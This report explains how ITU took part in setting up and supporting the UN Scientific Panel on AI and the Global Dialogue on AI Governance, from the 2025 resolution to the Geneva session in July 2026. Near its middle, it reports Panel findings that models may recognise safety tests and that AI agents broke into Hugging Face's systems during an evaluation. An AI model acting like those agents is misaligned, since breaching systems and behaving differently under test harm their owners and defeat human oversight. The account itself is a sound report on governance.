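# ITU support for the UN Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

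## What the General Assembly decided in 2025 and where it placed ITU

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel consists of 40 experts who assess the opportunities, risks and effects of artificial intelligence in a yearly report. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of at most two days where governments discuss AI governance with companies, researchers and civil society. Four UN organisations and offices share the work of staffing the Panel and the Dialogue, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's specialized agency for digital technologies.

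Specialized agencies such as ITU and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, are international organisations separate from the UN Secretariat. ITU has 194 member states, its own elected Secretary-General and its own budget. The ITU Council, made up of 48 of those states, governs the organisation between the Plenipotentiary Conferences, which all members attend every four years. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, runs the Secretariat in New York, including its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), but does not run ITU.

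ITU has worked on AI since 2017, most visibly through AI for Good, a programme with a yearly Global Summit in Geneva. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) cites over 50 UN partners in the programme and more than 470 AI standards published or in preparation. Over 11,000 people from 169 countries attended the 2025 summit and a companion UN event on the information society.

UN member states committed to creating the Panel and the Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts, had proposed both in its final report that year, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The member states left the terms of reference to a later negotiation, and the President of the General Assembly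 gave that task to Costa Rica and Spain. ODET supported their work, according to Digital Watch's *United Nations Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*.

### What each body does, and who decides

The Panel synthesises and analyses existing studies and does no research of its own. The Assembly asked it for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, which it presents at the Dialogue, and for shorter thematic briefs where its members see a need. The Panel's Co-Chairs also update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views.

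For the Dialogue the Assembly set seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to high-performance computing and the skills to use it;
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI;
- whether different governance approaches can work together;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
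- open-source software, open data and open models.

Participants can exchange practices and views on all of this, but they cannot make rules. The United Nations does not describe either body as a regulator, and it rules out enforcement by either.

Military AI is outside the remit of both the Panel and the Dialogue. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that followed the talks, objected to this limit while the text was still open. Its *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) warned that the limit could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military applications, despite their consequences for human rights. Delegations kept the limit and made it more explicit. However, the final wording excludes AI "for military purposes" rather than every system an army might use, so the Panel has room to study the civilian applications of a general-purpose model.

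The two bodies are controlled from New York. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 candidates for the Panel, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and no employee of the UN system, including ITU staff, may serve. The members elect two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and form their own working groups. For each Dialogue, the President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs, again one from each group of countries, who choose the main topics and write the summary. The Assembly may decide on the future of both bodies when it reviews the Compact at its eighty-second session.

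ITU takes none of these decisions. It enters the resolution in two places.

In paragraph 6 the Assembly decided to hold the 2026 Dialogue "back-to-back in the margins of" the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. In UN usage, this means that one meeting is held next to another but is not part of it. The clause set the Dialogue's location and approximate date but gave ITU no authority over the programme. For 2027 the Assembly placed the Dialogue next to the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation in New York.

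In paragraph 10, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to "facilitate, within existing resources and mandates, appropriate Secretariat support" for both bodies, using capacities from across the UN system, "including those of the Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence". The clause does not name ITU, but ITU co-chairs that group with UNESCO. The Secretary-General cannot order ITU, a separate organisation, to lend staff, and the request brought no new money. ITU's help therefore depends on its willingness and on what its members let it spend.

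The Assembly links ITU to the Panel and the Dialogue more weakly in paragraph 9, where it encourages all specialized agencies, including ITU, to take the work of both into account when they help countries build AI capacity.

### How ITU's place changed during the drafting

In February 2025 the negotiators had only an outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It included a secretariat "located within the UN, in coordination with UN agencies" and a Dialogue alongside existing conferences, including in New York and Geneva. The zero draft, the first full text, added names. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced that draft clause by clause with its comments. Later versions carried the title of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*. The two clauses that matter to ITU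 developed as follows.

| Version (2025) | Venue of the Dialogue | Secretariat support |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | New York in September 2025, Geneva in 2026; no mention of AI for Good | System-wide capacities, including ODET, ITU and UNESCO |
| Rev 2, 4 June | Margins of ITU's AI for Good summit in 2026, New York in 2027 | System-wide capacities; no names; "within existing resources and mandate" |
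| Rev 3, 24 June | Same venues, but only "initially"; Geneva and New York to alternate | Adds the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI |
| Rev 4, 17 July | As in Rev 3 | As in Rev 3 |
| Adopted text, 26 August | As in Rev 3 | As in Rev 3, with "mandates" in the plural |

ITU had its strongest position on staffing in the earliest text, the zero draft, which would have required the Secretary-General to "operationalize a Secretariat" with ITU as one of three named contributors. Seven civil-society organisations and three individual experts objected to this list in Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), dated 4 April, saying they were "deeply concerned" that it gave the UN human rights office no clear role. They also asked for a venue other than New York, citing the risks that civil-society groups from the global South faced there, and suggested Geneva.

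Delegations went through the zero draft five times between 1 April and 12 May, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. By early June they had moved the first full Dialogue to Geneva and removed all three names from the secretariat clause, to which the letter's signatories had wanted to add a fourth. It is unclear whether the letter influenced either change. In *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance, interpreted the removal of the names as a way to leave the Secretary-General more flexibility.

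Exactly when ITU's AI for Good summit entered the draft resolution is slightly uncertain. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) says that Rev 1, dated 15 May, placed the first Dialogue at the summit in 2026, but CADE's later comparison describes Rev 1 as still aiming for a first Dialogue in 2025. Either way, the summit was in the text by 4 June and stayed there.

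Global Partners Digital reported that the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries, could not support Rev 2 and wanted more help for developing countries in shaping their own AI policies. This objection was unrelated to ITU. The third revision, which the United Nations published on 24 June, expanded the theme of capacity gaps from two words to a full paragraph and added a theme on open-source software and open models. It also added the Inter-Agency Working Group to the secretariat clause, which gave ITU an indirect role three weeks after its name had been removed. But the word "initially" and the alternation between cities guaranteed ITU only one session beside its summit; a later Geneva Dialogue could meet alongside another UN conference.

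After that, the clauses on ITU barely changed. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors who led the talks, put Rev 4 under a silence procedure on 17 July, so the text would pass unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. It evidently did not pass, since *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), a copy of the UN's list of documents, shows a fifth revision on 1 August. The remaining disagreement was over what the meetings should lead to. Under Rev 4, governments would still have negotiated a declaration on priorities for AI governance. The adopted text provides only for consultations on "common understandings", which the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue will lead. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes this as the most significant change from Rev 4.

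The President of the General Assembly, rather than a group of states, submitted the final draft, A/79/L.118, according to the Assembly's record of 18 August. Member states adopted it without a vote on 26 August, according to the Assembly's entry for the resolution. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, stressed capacity-building, and Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence. Judging by the UN's summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, neither mentioned ITU.

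The June 2025 deletion had little practical effect on ITU. By April 2026, both bodies had a joint secretariat with staff from ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Executive Office of the Secretary-General, according to ITU's report to its Council, *Collaboration with the United Nations System* (2026). The zero draft had named three of these four entities.

### The Inter-Agency Working Group on AI

ITU re-entered the text through a working group that began as an internal UN body. The Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB), chaired by the Secretary-General, brings together the heads of UN organisations, and its High-Level Committee on Programmes (HLCP) handles common policy. In October 2020 the committee set up the working group on AI for a limited time, led by ITU and UNESCO. CEB's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)* lists the group's tasks as exchanging information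 within the UN system, strengthening the system's own capacity, complementing existing efforts and helping agencies cooperate on capacity-building for member states. These tasks did not include serving as the secretariat of an intergovernmental meeting. The group's main products were ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI, which the Board endorsed in 2022; a white paper on AI governance in 2024; and a searchable catalogue of more than 700 UN projects on AI.

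When the Assembly included the group in paragraph 10, the group's mandate had about two months left. The committee had extended it for only twelve months in October 2024, and the committee's chair had since made clear that there would be no further extension. The committee ended the mandate at its October 2025 session. According to the session report (CEB, 2026), there was no further extension because the committee's subsidiary groups have time limits and exist for coordination inside the UN.

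At the session, ITU's Deputy Secretary-General, Tomas Lamanauskas, and UNESCO's AI coordinator, Max Kendrick, proposed that the group continue as a stand-alone mechanism outside the committee, with new terms of reference that would include support for the Panel and the Dialogue. Committee members strongly supported the idea, but they formally decided only to take note of the group's final report and close its mandate. CEB has recorded no new parent body for the successor. ITU now describes the group as a "stable institutional coordination mechanism", with itself and UNESCO as both co-chairs and secretariat. The two agencies already led the group under the committee, which no longer supervises it.

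The successor is also linked to ODET through a separate UN group on digital technologies, which ITU and ODET co-chair. ITU, ODET and UNESCO lead that group's subgroup on AI. ITU reported in December 2025 that the subgroup meets regularly with the Inter-Agency Working Group to pass UN contributions to the processes that the Compact created.

Sources differ on how many members the group has. CEB gives nearly 50 entities. ITU told its Council "over 40" in April 2026, but its web page for the group, *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, gives "over 50". The higher figure may come partly from ITU's yearly inventory of UN work on AI, to which 53 entities contributed in 2025. The difference matters little because only a few members staff the two joint secretariats.

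### ITU's own reading

ITU set out its view of the resolution in the last chapter of *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), under the heading "A vision for 2026". The chapter introduces both new bodies in a few lines, then quotes one of the resolution's twelve paragraphs in full, paragraph 6, which mentions the AI for Good summit. It leaves out paragraph 7, on the Co-Chairs' control of topics and summary.

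ITU had a reason to dwell on the venue, because since 2024 it had held a yearly meeting with a very similar name, the AI Governance Dialogue, at its own summit. On the page after the quotation, ITU suggests that the "Ten Pillars for AI Governance", the co-chairs' summary of ITU's July 2025 meeting, "could provide a valuable input" to the UN's Dialogue. In ITU's foreword, Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin offers the whole report as input. The resolution does not prevent this, since the Dialogue is open to all relevant stakeholders, but it gives ITU's summary no more weight than a paper from a government or a university.

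In its December 2025 report, ITU quoted paragraph 10 and wrote that the resolution "underscored" the role of the Working Group. This somewhat overstates the clause, which gives the group as one example of the capacities available to the Secretary-General. ITU claimed less about its role in the Dialogue, which it described as "hosted by the UN Secretary-General with ITU's support". Even this goes slightly beyond the text, because the Assembly named no host. It decided to convene the Dialogue and asked the Secretary-General to arrange the staff.

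## ITU's part in setting up and supporting the Scientific Panel

ITU's first task under the resolution was to help choose the Panel's members. The Secretary-General's call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations. The UN assessed their expertise in AI and related fields, then picked 40 to give the Panel a mix of disciplines, regions and genders, with members from both developed and developing countries. It also gave "due consideration" to nominations from member states.

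The list of 40 followed a review of the applications by ITU, ODET and UNESCO. Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, called it an "independent review" but did not describe what each body had done. ITU told its Council in March 2026 that it had played "an active role in the selection process" and gave no further detail. It is therefore unclear whether ITU staff read all 2,600 applications or only a share, whether the three bodies scored candidates separately, and who settled disagreements. The description "independent" is also questionable, because ODET belongs to the Secretariat that Guterres runs and all three bodies went on to staff the Panel.

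Guterres announced the 40 names on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The list had 19 women and 21 men. The United States, China and Germany had two members each, the most the resolution allows for any nationality.

The General Assembly voted on the whole list on 12 February at the request of the United States. It had adopted the resolution in August without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. The panel members' terms run until 11 February 2029.

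Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and warned of a potential conflict of interest. Ukraine's was the only objection in the UN's summary of the debate that concerned a particular person whom ITU and the other reviewers had screened.

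### The US objection and the UN's answer

Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. She said that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to the influence of authoritarian regimes, and that the Trump administration was concerned about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

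The UN's answer must be inferred from its general statements about the Panel. The UN can point out that the Panel is not a regulator. This is a good answer about formal power, because the United States is free to ignore the Panel's reports. It is a less complete answer about influence, because the UN wants the Panel's evidence to inform governments' decisions.

The UN held an open call and has disclosed the selection criteria, the number of applicants and the names of the three reviewing bodies. Outsiders still cannot check why it chose any of the 40 members over the more than 2,560 people it turned down, so the US complaint about transparency has some merit. The complaint applies to ITU's work as much as to ODET's and UNESCO's, although neither the UN's summary nor the Associated Press reports Lovelace mentioning ITU or calling any member unqualified. Two of the 40, Vipin Kumar and Martha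 Palmer, are professors at American universities.

### Who staffs the Panel

ITU has a smaller role in the Panel's secretariat than in the Dialogue's, which it coordinates with UNESCO. ITU reported in April 2026 that ODET coordinates the Panel's secretariat.

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) ends with a staff list that shows the difference. The list has 21 names, including ODET's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the secretariat.

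| Organisation | People | Work for the Panel |
|---|---|---|
| ODET | 9 | Coordination, fundraising, logistics, communications |
| UNESCO | 3 | Rapporteurs |
| United Nations University | 3 | Editing and drafting |
| ITU | 2 | Rapporteurs |
| UN human rights office | 2 | Rapporteurs |
| UN Industrial Development Organization | 1 | Rapporteur |
| UN Department of Peace Operations | 1 | Rapporteur |

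The Panel does not describe the rapporteurs' duties. In UN meetings, a rapporteur usually records the discussion and drafts a summary. The human rights office has as many rapporteurs as ITU. In 2025, civil-society groups had worried that the zero draft left it out. The list includes nobody from the Executive Office of the Secretary-General, although that office is part of the joint secretariat.

The UN describes the secretariat's role as "enabling", covering logistics, administration and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". In its March report to the Council, ITU said that it was working with ODET and UNESCO to get the Panel running and was using the Inter-Agency Working Group to coordinate across the UN system. The joint secretariat was also helping the Panel's Co-Chairs to establish thematic working groups "and other substantive elements". ITU and its partners could advise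 on these groups but not impose them. This help still went beyond logistics, because how a subject is divided into groups can shape the resulting report. ITU did not separate its own contribution from those of ODET and UNESCO.

### The first meetings and the preliminary report

The Panel held its first meeting online on 3 March 2026, with Guterres and the heads of the organisations in the joint secretariat. The members elected two Co-Chairs: Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2018, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

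On the day of the vote, Spain offered to host the first in-person meeting, which was planned for Madrid from 22 to 24 April, according to ITU's March report. The meeting almost certainly took place, since the Panel reports holding a three-day in-person plenary between March and July and thanks the Spanish government for its support, though it does not name the city. The members also held more than 60 virtual meetings in those months.

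The Panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July, five days before the Geneva Dialogue. The UN and ITU had announced an annual report for that date. The Panel, which had about three months for the work, called its text preliminary and planned its first comprehensive report for 2027, according to its press release.

The Panel's central finding is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to measure or govern them. Governments therefore face an "evidence dilemma", because if they wait for firm evidence, it may come too late to act on. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and some models may recognise that they are being tested. A handful of companies build the most advanced models, and the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, against 15% for China. Most of the world's 7,000 or more languages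 remain poorly served, and countries that only have access to AI have little say in how others develop it. AI has brought measurable benefits where institutions were ready for it. In India, it helped screen over 600,000 people for a diabetic eye disease, within a care network that could treat them. The Panel regards AI agents, which plan and act towards goals with little supervision, as a "step change" for governance because reliable methods for controlling them are lacking. It also warns that AI-generated falsehoods and persuasive chatbots can erode a shared sense of reality, and that AI is changing human rights, with particular dangers for children.

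The Panel has not yet published its comprehensive report, which will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. In the meantime it has issued thematic briefs, including one on 21 September about AI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was evaluating them. The members had written in July that reliable control over such agents was lacking, and the incident gave them a real case to examine. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together outside the laboratory. The members did not predict a severe loss of control, but they concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable agents.

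Another brief, on AI capacity-building, is closer to ITU's field. The UN Innovation Network (UNIN) listed it on 20 November. China had asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" on the day of the vote. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the Panel found that countries can build capacity without developing frontier models and that access to AI is not enough to benefit from it. The network lists ODET, not ITU, as the responsible UN entity.

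### How independent the Panel is

UN employees may not sit on the Panel, but they screened its members and support its work. The Panel's forty experts have no staff of their own and need people to organise meetings and edit text, so some dependence on UN staff is hard to avoid. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the general difficulty in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*: governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence. He writes that bodies lose their authority when they fail to balance the two.

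The Panel's members have the legal status of UN experts on mission and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. They must disclose financial, professional and personal interests. The three drafters from the United Nations University answer to the Panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters. The Panel does not state such a rule for the nine rapporteurs, including the two from ITU, but it says it had full discretion over the report's content. The United Nations says the findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

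In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) judged these protections insufficient. The five researchers, from Umeå University in Sweden, found no evidence that anyone had captured the Panel, but they argued that readers could not verify its independence. The Panel had named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and it had not published its members' declarations of interest. The researchers also objected that the report presented a "smoothed broad consensus" although the Panel's task included documenting disagreement. They wanted a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, because ODET has its own policy mandate. Dignum, who sat on the advisory body that proposed the Panel, is not hostile to the project.

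Their case is strongest on disclosure. Panel members must declare their interests to the UN, but the declarations are not public, whereas the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. Public declarations would have made Ukraine's complaint about Neznamov easier to assess. In February, the British representative also urged the members to agree on rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements, and to publish them. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for a published method.

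They are less convincing when they ask whether governments might filter the Panel's findings, as governments do when they approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The UN's statement that it neither reviews nor approves the findings, and the Panel's own statement about its discretion, largely answer this question. Governments may still influence what the Panel studies, since its members have said they are ready to take on new tasks from member states.

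This critique does not mention ITU, but the proposed firewall would affect it because ITU's two rapporteurs work in the secretariat that Tucker and colleagues want to separate from the science.

### ITU's mark on the findings

The *Preliminary Report* shows few signs of ITU's involvement. Its 386 references include at least two publications that ITU issued or co-published, a joint statement on children's rights and a report on electronic waste, compared with at least six from UNESCO. The Panel cites a review of tutoring software and an OECD study of schools for the share of the world's population that is offline, even though this figure falls within ITU's own area of statistics.

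The members do not favour ITU when they discuss AI for Good, which suggests that the agency did not steer the text for its own benefit. They list ITU's summit among the places where AI developers, governments and scientists already meet, but describe all of these as "thematic, partial and ad hoc" and suggest a continuous platform based at the United Nations. In the same passage, they give two examples of standards bodies, a joint committee of ISO and IEC (the two main general standards organisations) and the engineers' association IEEE. They do not include ITU, which also issues AI standards.

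Citations are only a rough measure, however, because a rapporteur can affect a report by deciding which points from a discussion go into the summary, and this would not show in the references. The Panel published no drafts or records of its deliberations alongside the report, so outsiders cannot tell which passages the ITU rapporteurs worked on or what the members changed.

ITU may have had more influence earlier, when it helped choose the report's authors. Tucker and colleagues observe that the report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members. A different group of 40 might well have emphasised other topics. But Guterres drew up the final list, and ITU has not disclosed which candidates its reviewers favoured or whether he followed their advice.

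## ITU's part in the Dialogue, from the New York launch to the Geneva session

ITU did more for the Dialogue than for the Panel, but it had no leading role when the Dialogue began. Annalena Baerbock, President of the General Assembly, launched it on 25 September 2025 at a three-hour meeting in New York. The United Nations' *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists seven people due to speak first: Baerbock, Guterres, the prime ministers of Spain and Bhutan, and ministers from Costa Rica, the United Arab Emirates and China. Like any UN organisation, ITU could ask to speak for a few minutes in the plenary that followed. IISD (2025) describes the meeting as an opportunity for specialized agencies to share their expectations of the first session, but it is unclear whether ITU spoke.

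At the launch, Guterres promised an "inclusive, stable home for AI governance coordination efforts" that would complement the work of the OECD and the G7. Baerbock (2025), in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, named three problems: a few companies and countries hold most of the technology, rules lag behind it, and it uses a great deal of energy.

Most governments supported the new forum, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. China wanted to keep AI governance from becoming "a game of the club of wealthy nations". The United States stayed away from the launch. A day earlier, at the Security Council, the White House's science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, had rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The American companies Microsoft and Meta did take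 part.

ITU's own event that month, Digital@UNGA, was separate from the Dialogue's launch. ITU and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) held its main gathering at UN headquarters on 23 September, two days before the launch, according to ITU's *Digital for Good* (2025). Digital@UNGA showcased digital projects, with corporate sponsors and more than 40 further sessions in New York and online. ITU (2025) reported that Microsoft pledged there to help 20 million people earn a qualification in AI skills. The resolution gave this event no role. In its April 2026 report to its Council, ITU calls Digital@UNGA its "flagship event" and credits the Assembly's President with the Dialogue's launch.

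### The secretariat and its consultations

ITU's main work came afterwards, when it and UNESCO coordinated the joint secretariat that prepared the Geneva session, with support from ODET and the Executive Office of the Secretary-General. The secretariat worked for the two Co-Chairs whom Baerbock had appointed, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, both ambassadors to the UN in New York. Guterres invited the governments. The secretariat helped with the consultations, the programme and a roadmap showing how governments and others could contribute. The Co-Chairs kept the authority the resolution gave them over the main topics and the summary.

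Tammsaar told journalists on the opening day that preparations had taken 248 days, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Media stakeout* (2026). By that count, they began at the end of October 2025.

ITU's reports to its Council do not separate its share of the work from UNESCO's. After the session, ITU wrote in *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* that it had "coordinated preparations", without mentioning UNESCO in that sentence. The two agencies did this work jointly, as ITU's Secretary-General said in her opening speech.

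The secretariat consulted governments in person and online. It reached other UN organisations through the Inter-Agency Working Group. It consulted companies, researchers and civil society online and alongside the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. ITU told its Council that the Co-Chairs would visit Geneva in April to meet diplomats, international organisations and other groups based there.

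The Global Network Initiative (a coalition of technology companies, human rights groups and academics) and a law university in Delhi organised discussions at the Indian summit to prepare contributions to the Dialogue. Participants then made submissions, according to the Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026).

People from developing countries could apply for help with travel to Geneva. The joint secretariat chose the recipients after a worldwide call. The ASEAN Foundation, the German political foundations Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and Heinrich Böll Foundation, and Slovakia's foreign ministry contributed money or help in kind. The United Nations names these donors in its FAQ on the Dialogue, in line with the resolution's transparency rule, but does not give the amounts or the number of people who received support.

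### From 1,532 submissions to four clusters

The broadest channel for input was an online portal, where governments, organisations and individuals could send written submissions until 30 April 2026. The organisers asked which of the resolution's seven themes mattered most and what would make the first session a success. They received 1,532 submissions.

According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group of contributors to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did the social, economic and cultural implications of AI. ITU gave the order of these priorities but not how far apart they were. More than 500 submissions, about a third, asked for the process to continue after July. The Assembly had already provided for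 a second Dialogue in 2027.

The organisers grouped the seven themes into four clusters, each with its own discussion, and gave capacity-building and safety separate places in the programme. The table follows Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* in matching clusters to themes, and adds a point that ITU reported from each discussion.

| Cluster | Themes from the resolution | A point from the discussion |
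|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | People want better jobs, health and public services rather than better AI (Lacina Koné, Smart Africa) |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps; open-source software, open data and open models | The lack of capacity to oversee AI is a neglected divide (Urvashi Aneja, Digital Futures Lab) |
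| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Safety; whether governance approaches can work together | Countries need to connect their approaches, not make them uniform (Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister) |
| Human rights | Human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | AI systems need concrete human rights obligations and red lines (several panellists) |

The submissions probably did not produce this structure. The United Nations proposed the four clusters on its website while it was still inviting written inputs, and it attributes the grouping to feedback from member states. The submissions could more easily have influenced the narrower subtopics and the questions for each discussion, which the organisers developed through the wider consultations.

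### Two days at Palexpo

The session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. The UN counts over 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers. More than 1,000 companies, civil-society groups and other organisations also took part. At least 30 of the UN's 193 member states sent no delegation, although the UN describes the Dialogue as bringing all of them together.

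The UN's figure is the safest because the organisers gave it after the event, but other counts differ. On the first day, Tammsaar cited more than 4,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 from more than 170 countries, while the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200. The higher numbers may include people who registered but did not come.

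The programme had 12 official sessions. After the opening ceremony, the Panel presented its preliminary report. Governments and other participants then made statements in plenary, and the four clusters met separately, up to two at a time. A member state and a non-governmental participant co-chaired each cluster. The second day ended with a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which speakers compared the UN's work with other AI initiatives, and a closing session. There were also 59 side events.

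ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, spoke third at the opening, after Guterres and Baerbock and before the heads of UNESCO and ODET. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Bogdan-Martin (2026) said that the internet had been reaching homes for a decade before governments and others met in Geneva to discuss its effects on society, but that the UN had needed only three years with generative AI. She described ITU's role as coordinating the secretariat with UNESCO and bringing in expertise through the Inter-Agency Working Group. She proposed no rules or policies, which fit ITU's role of supporting the Co-Chairs.

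On the second day, ITU presented some of its own work when its Deputy Secretary-General, Tomas Lamanauskas, joined officials from UNESCO and UNDP to launch an expanded version of the UN AI Resource Hub, the working group's catalogue of AI projects. In December 2025, the General Assembly had asked the group to map the UN's AI training and fellowships and report the results to the Dialogue. The catalogue now had more than 1,000 entries, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, but only 87 initiatives involved more than one UN organisation. These figures were useful evidence for governments that wanted help with capacity-building, and they showed how little UN bodies work together.

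It is less clear which cluster ITU supported. The UN says its organisations gave substantive support to all four, but its FAQ does not list which organisation supported which cluster. ITU's own accounts of the session mention coordination of the whole event but no particular cluster. ITU's expertise fits two of the clusters best. Its technical standards are relevant to making safety approaches compatible, and its work on internet access is relevant to AI divides.

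### The United States and China

The United States had missed the launch and voted against the Panel's membership in February, but it sent working-level officials to Geneva. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House's science and technology office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The forum does not negotiate agreements, so her speech did not commit Washington to anything, but the United States was more engaged than it had been in September.

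Tanner and colleagues also describe the EU's statement, which called for a credible, independent scientific baseline, but they do not describe one by China. China's part in the session is therefore harder to judge than its part in the launch, where a vice foreign minister was among the scheduled opening speakers. China was more visible at other events in the month of the session. At the AI for Good summit, a Chinese government research institute launched an international initiative on testing AI models. In Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

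### What reached the Co-Chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar drew on the written submissions, the consultations and the two days of discussion for their summary. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds significant promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity rather than access alone.
- Persistent divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
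- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

These are the Co-Chairs' own observations, which governments did not negotiate.

Two of the four areas include capacity-building, which governments put first in their submissions. Most other groups put safety first, but it has no area of its own. The areas cover it only in part, through the weighing of risks, the protection of children and a call for "inclusive and interoperable approaches", which appears in the fuller wording given by the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

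The four areas resemble the governments' ranking more than the other groups'. This does not prove that the Co-Chairs neglected safety, since they were looking for agreement rather than the most popular topic. Governments can agree that they want more computing power and skills while disagreeing about what AI developers should be required to do.

The session also had results outside the summary. Guterres announced a pledge on child safety and a UN-supported network for AI capacity-building. The organisers had opened an online Partnerships Hub in May, where governments and others listed more than 350 commitments and projects. López told journalists that participants had asked for "more than simple speeches" and presented the hub as a practical response. Listing is voluntary, and López described the entries as initiatives "already happening", so they cannot all be credited to the Dialogue.

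### Sharing a week with AI for Good

The Dialogue and ITU's AI for Good summit shared a venue but required separate registrations. The summit opened on 7 July, the Dialogue's second day, and ran until 10 July. The yearly forum of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) ran from 6 to 10 July. ITU organises the forum with UNESCO, UNDP and the UN's trade and development body.

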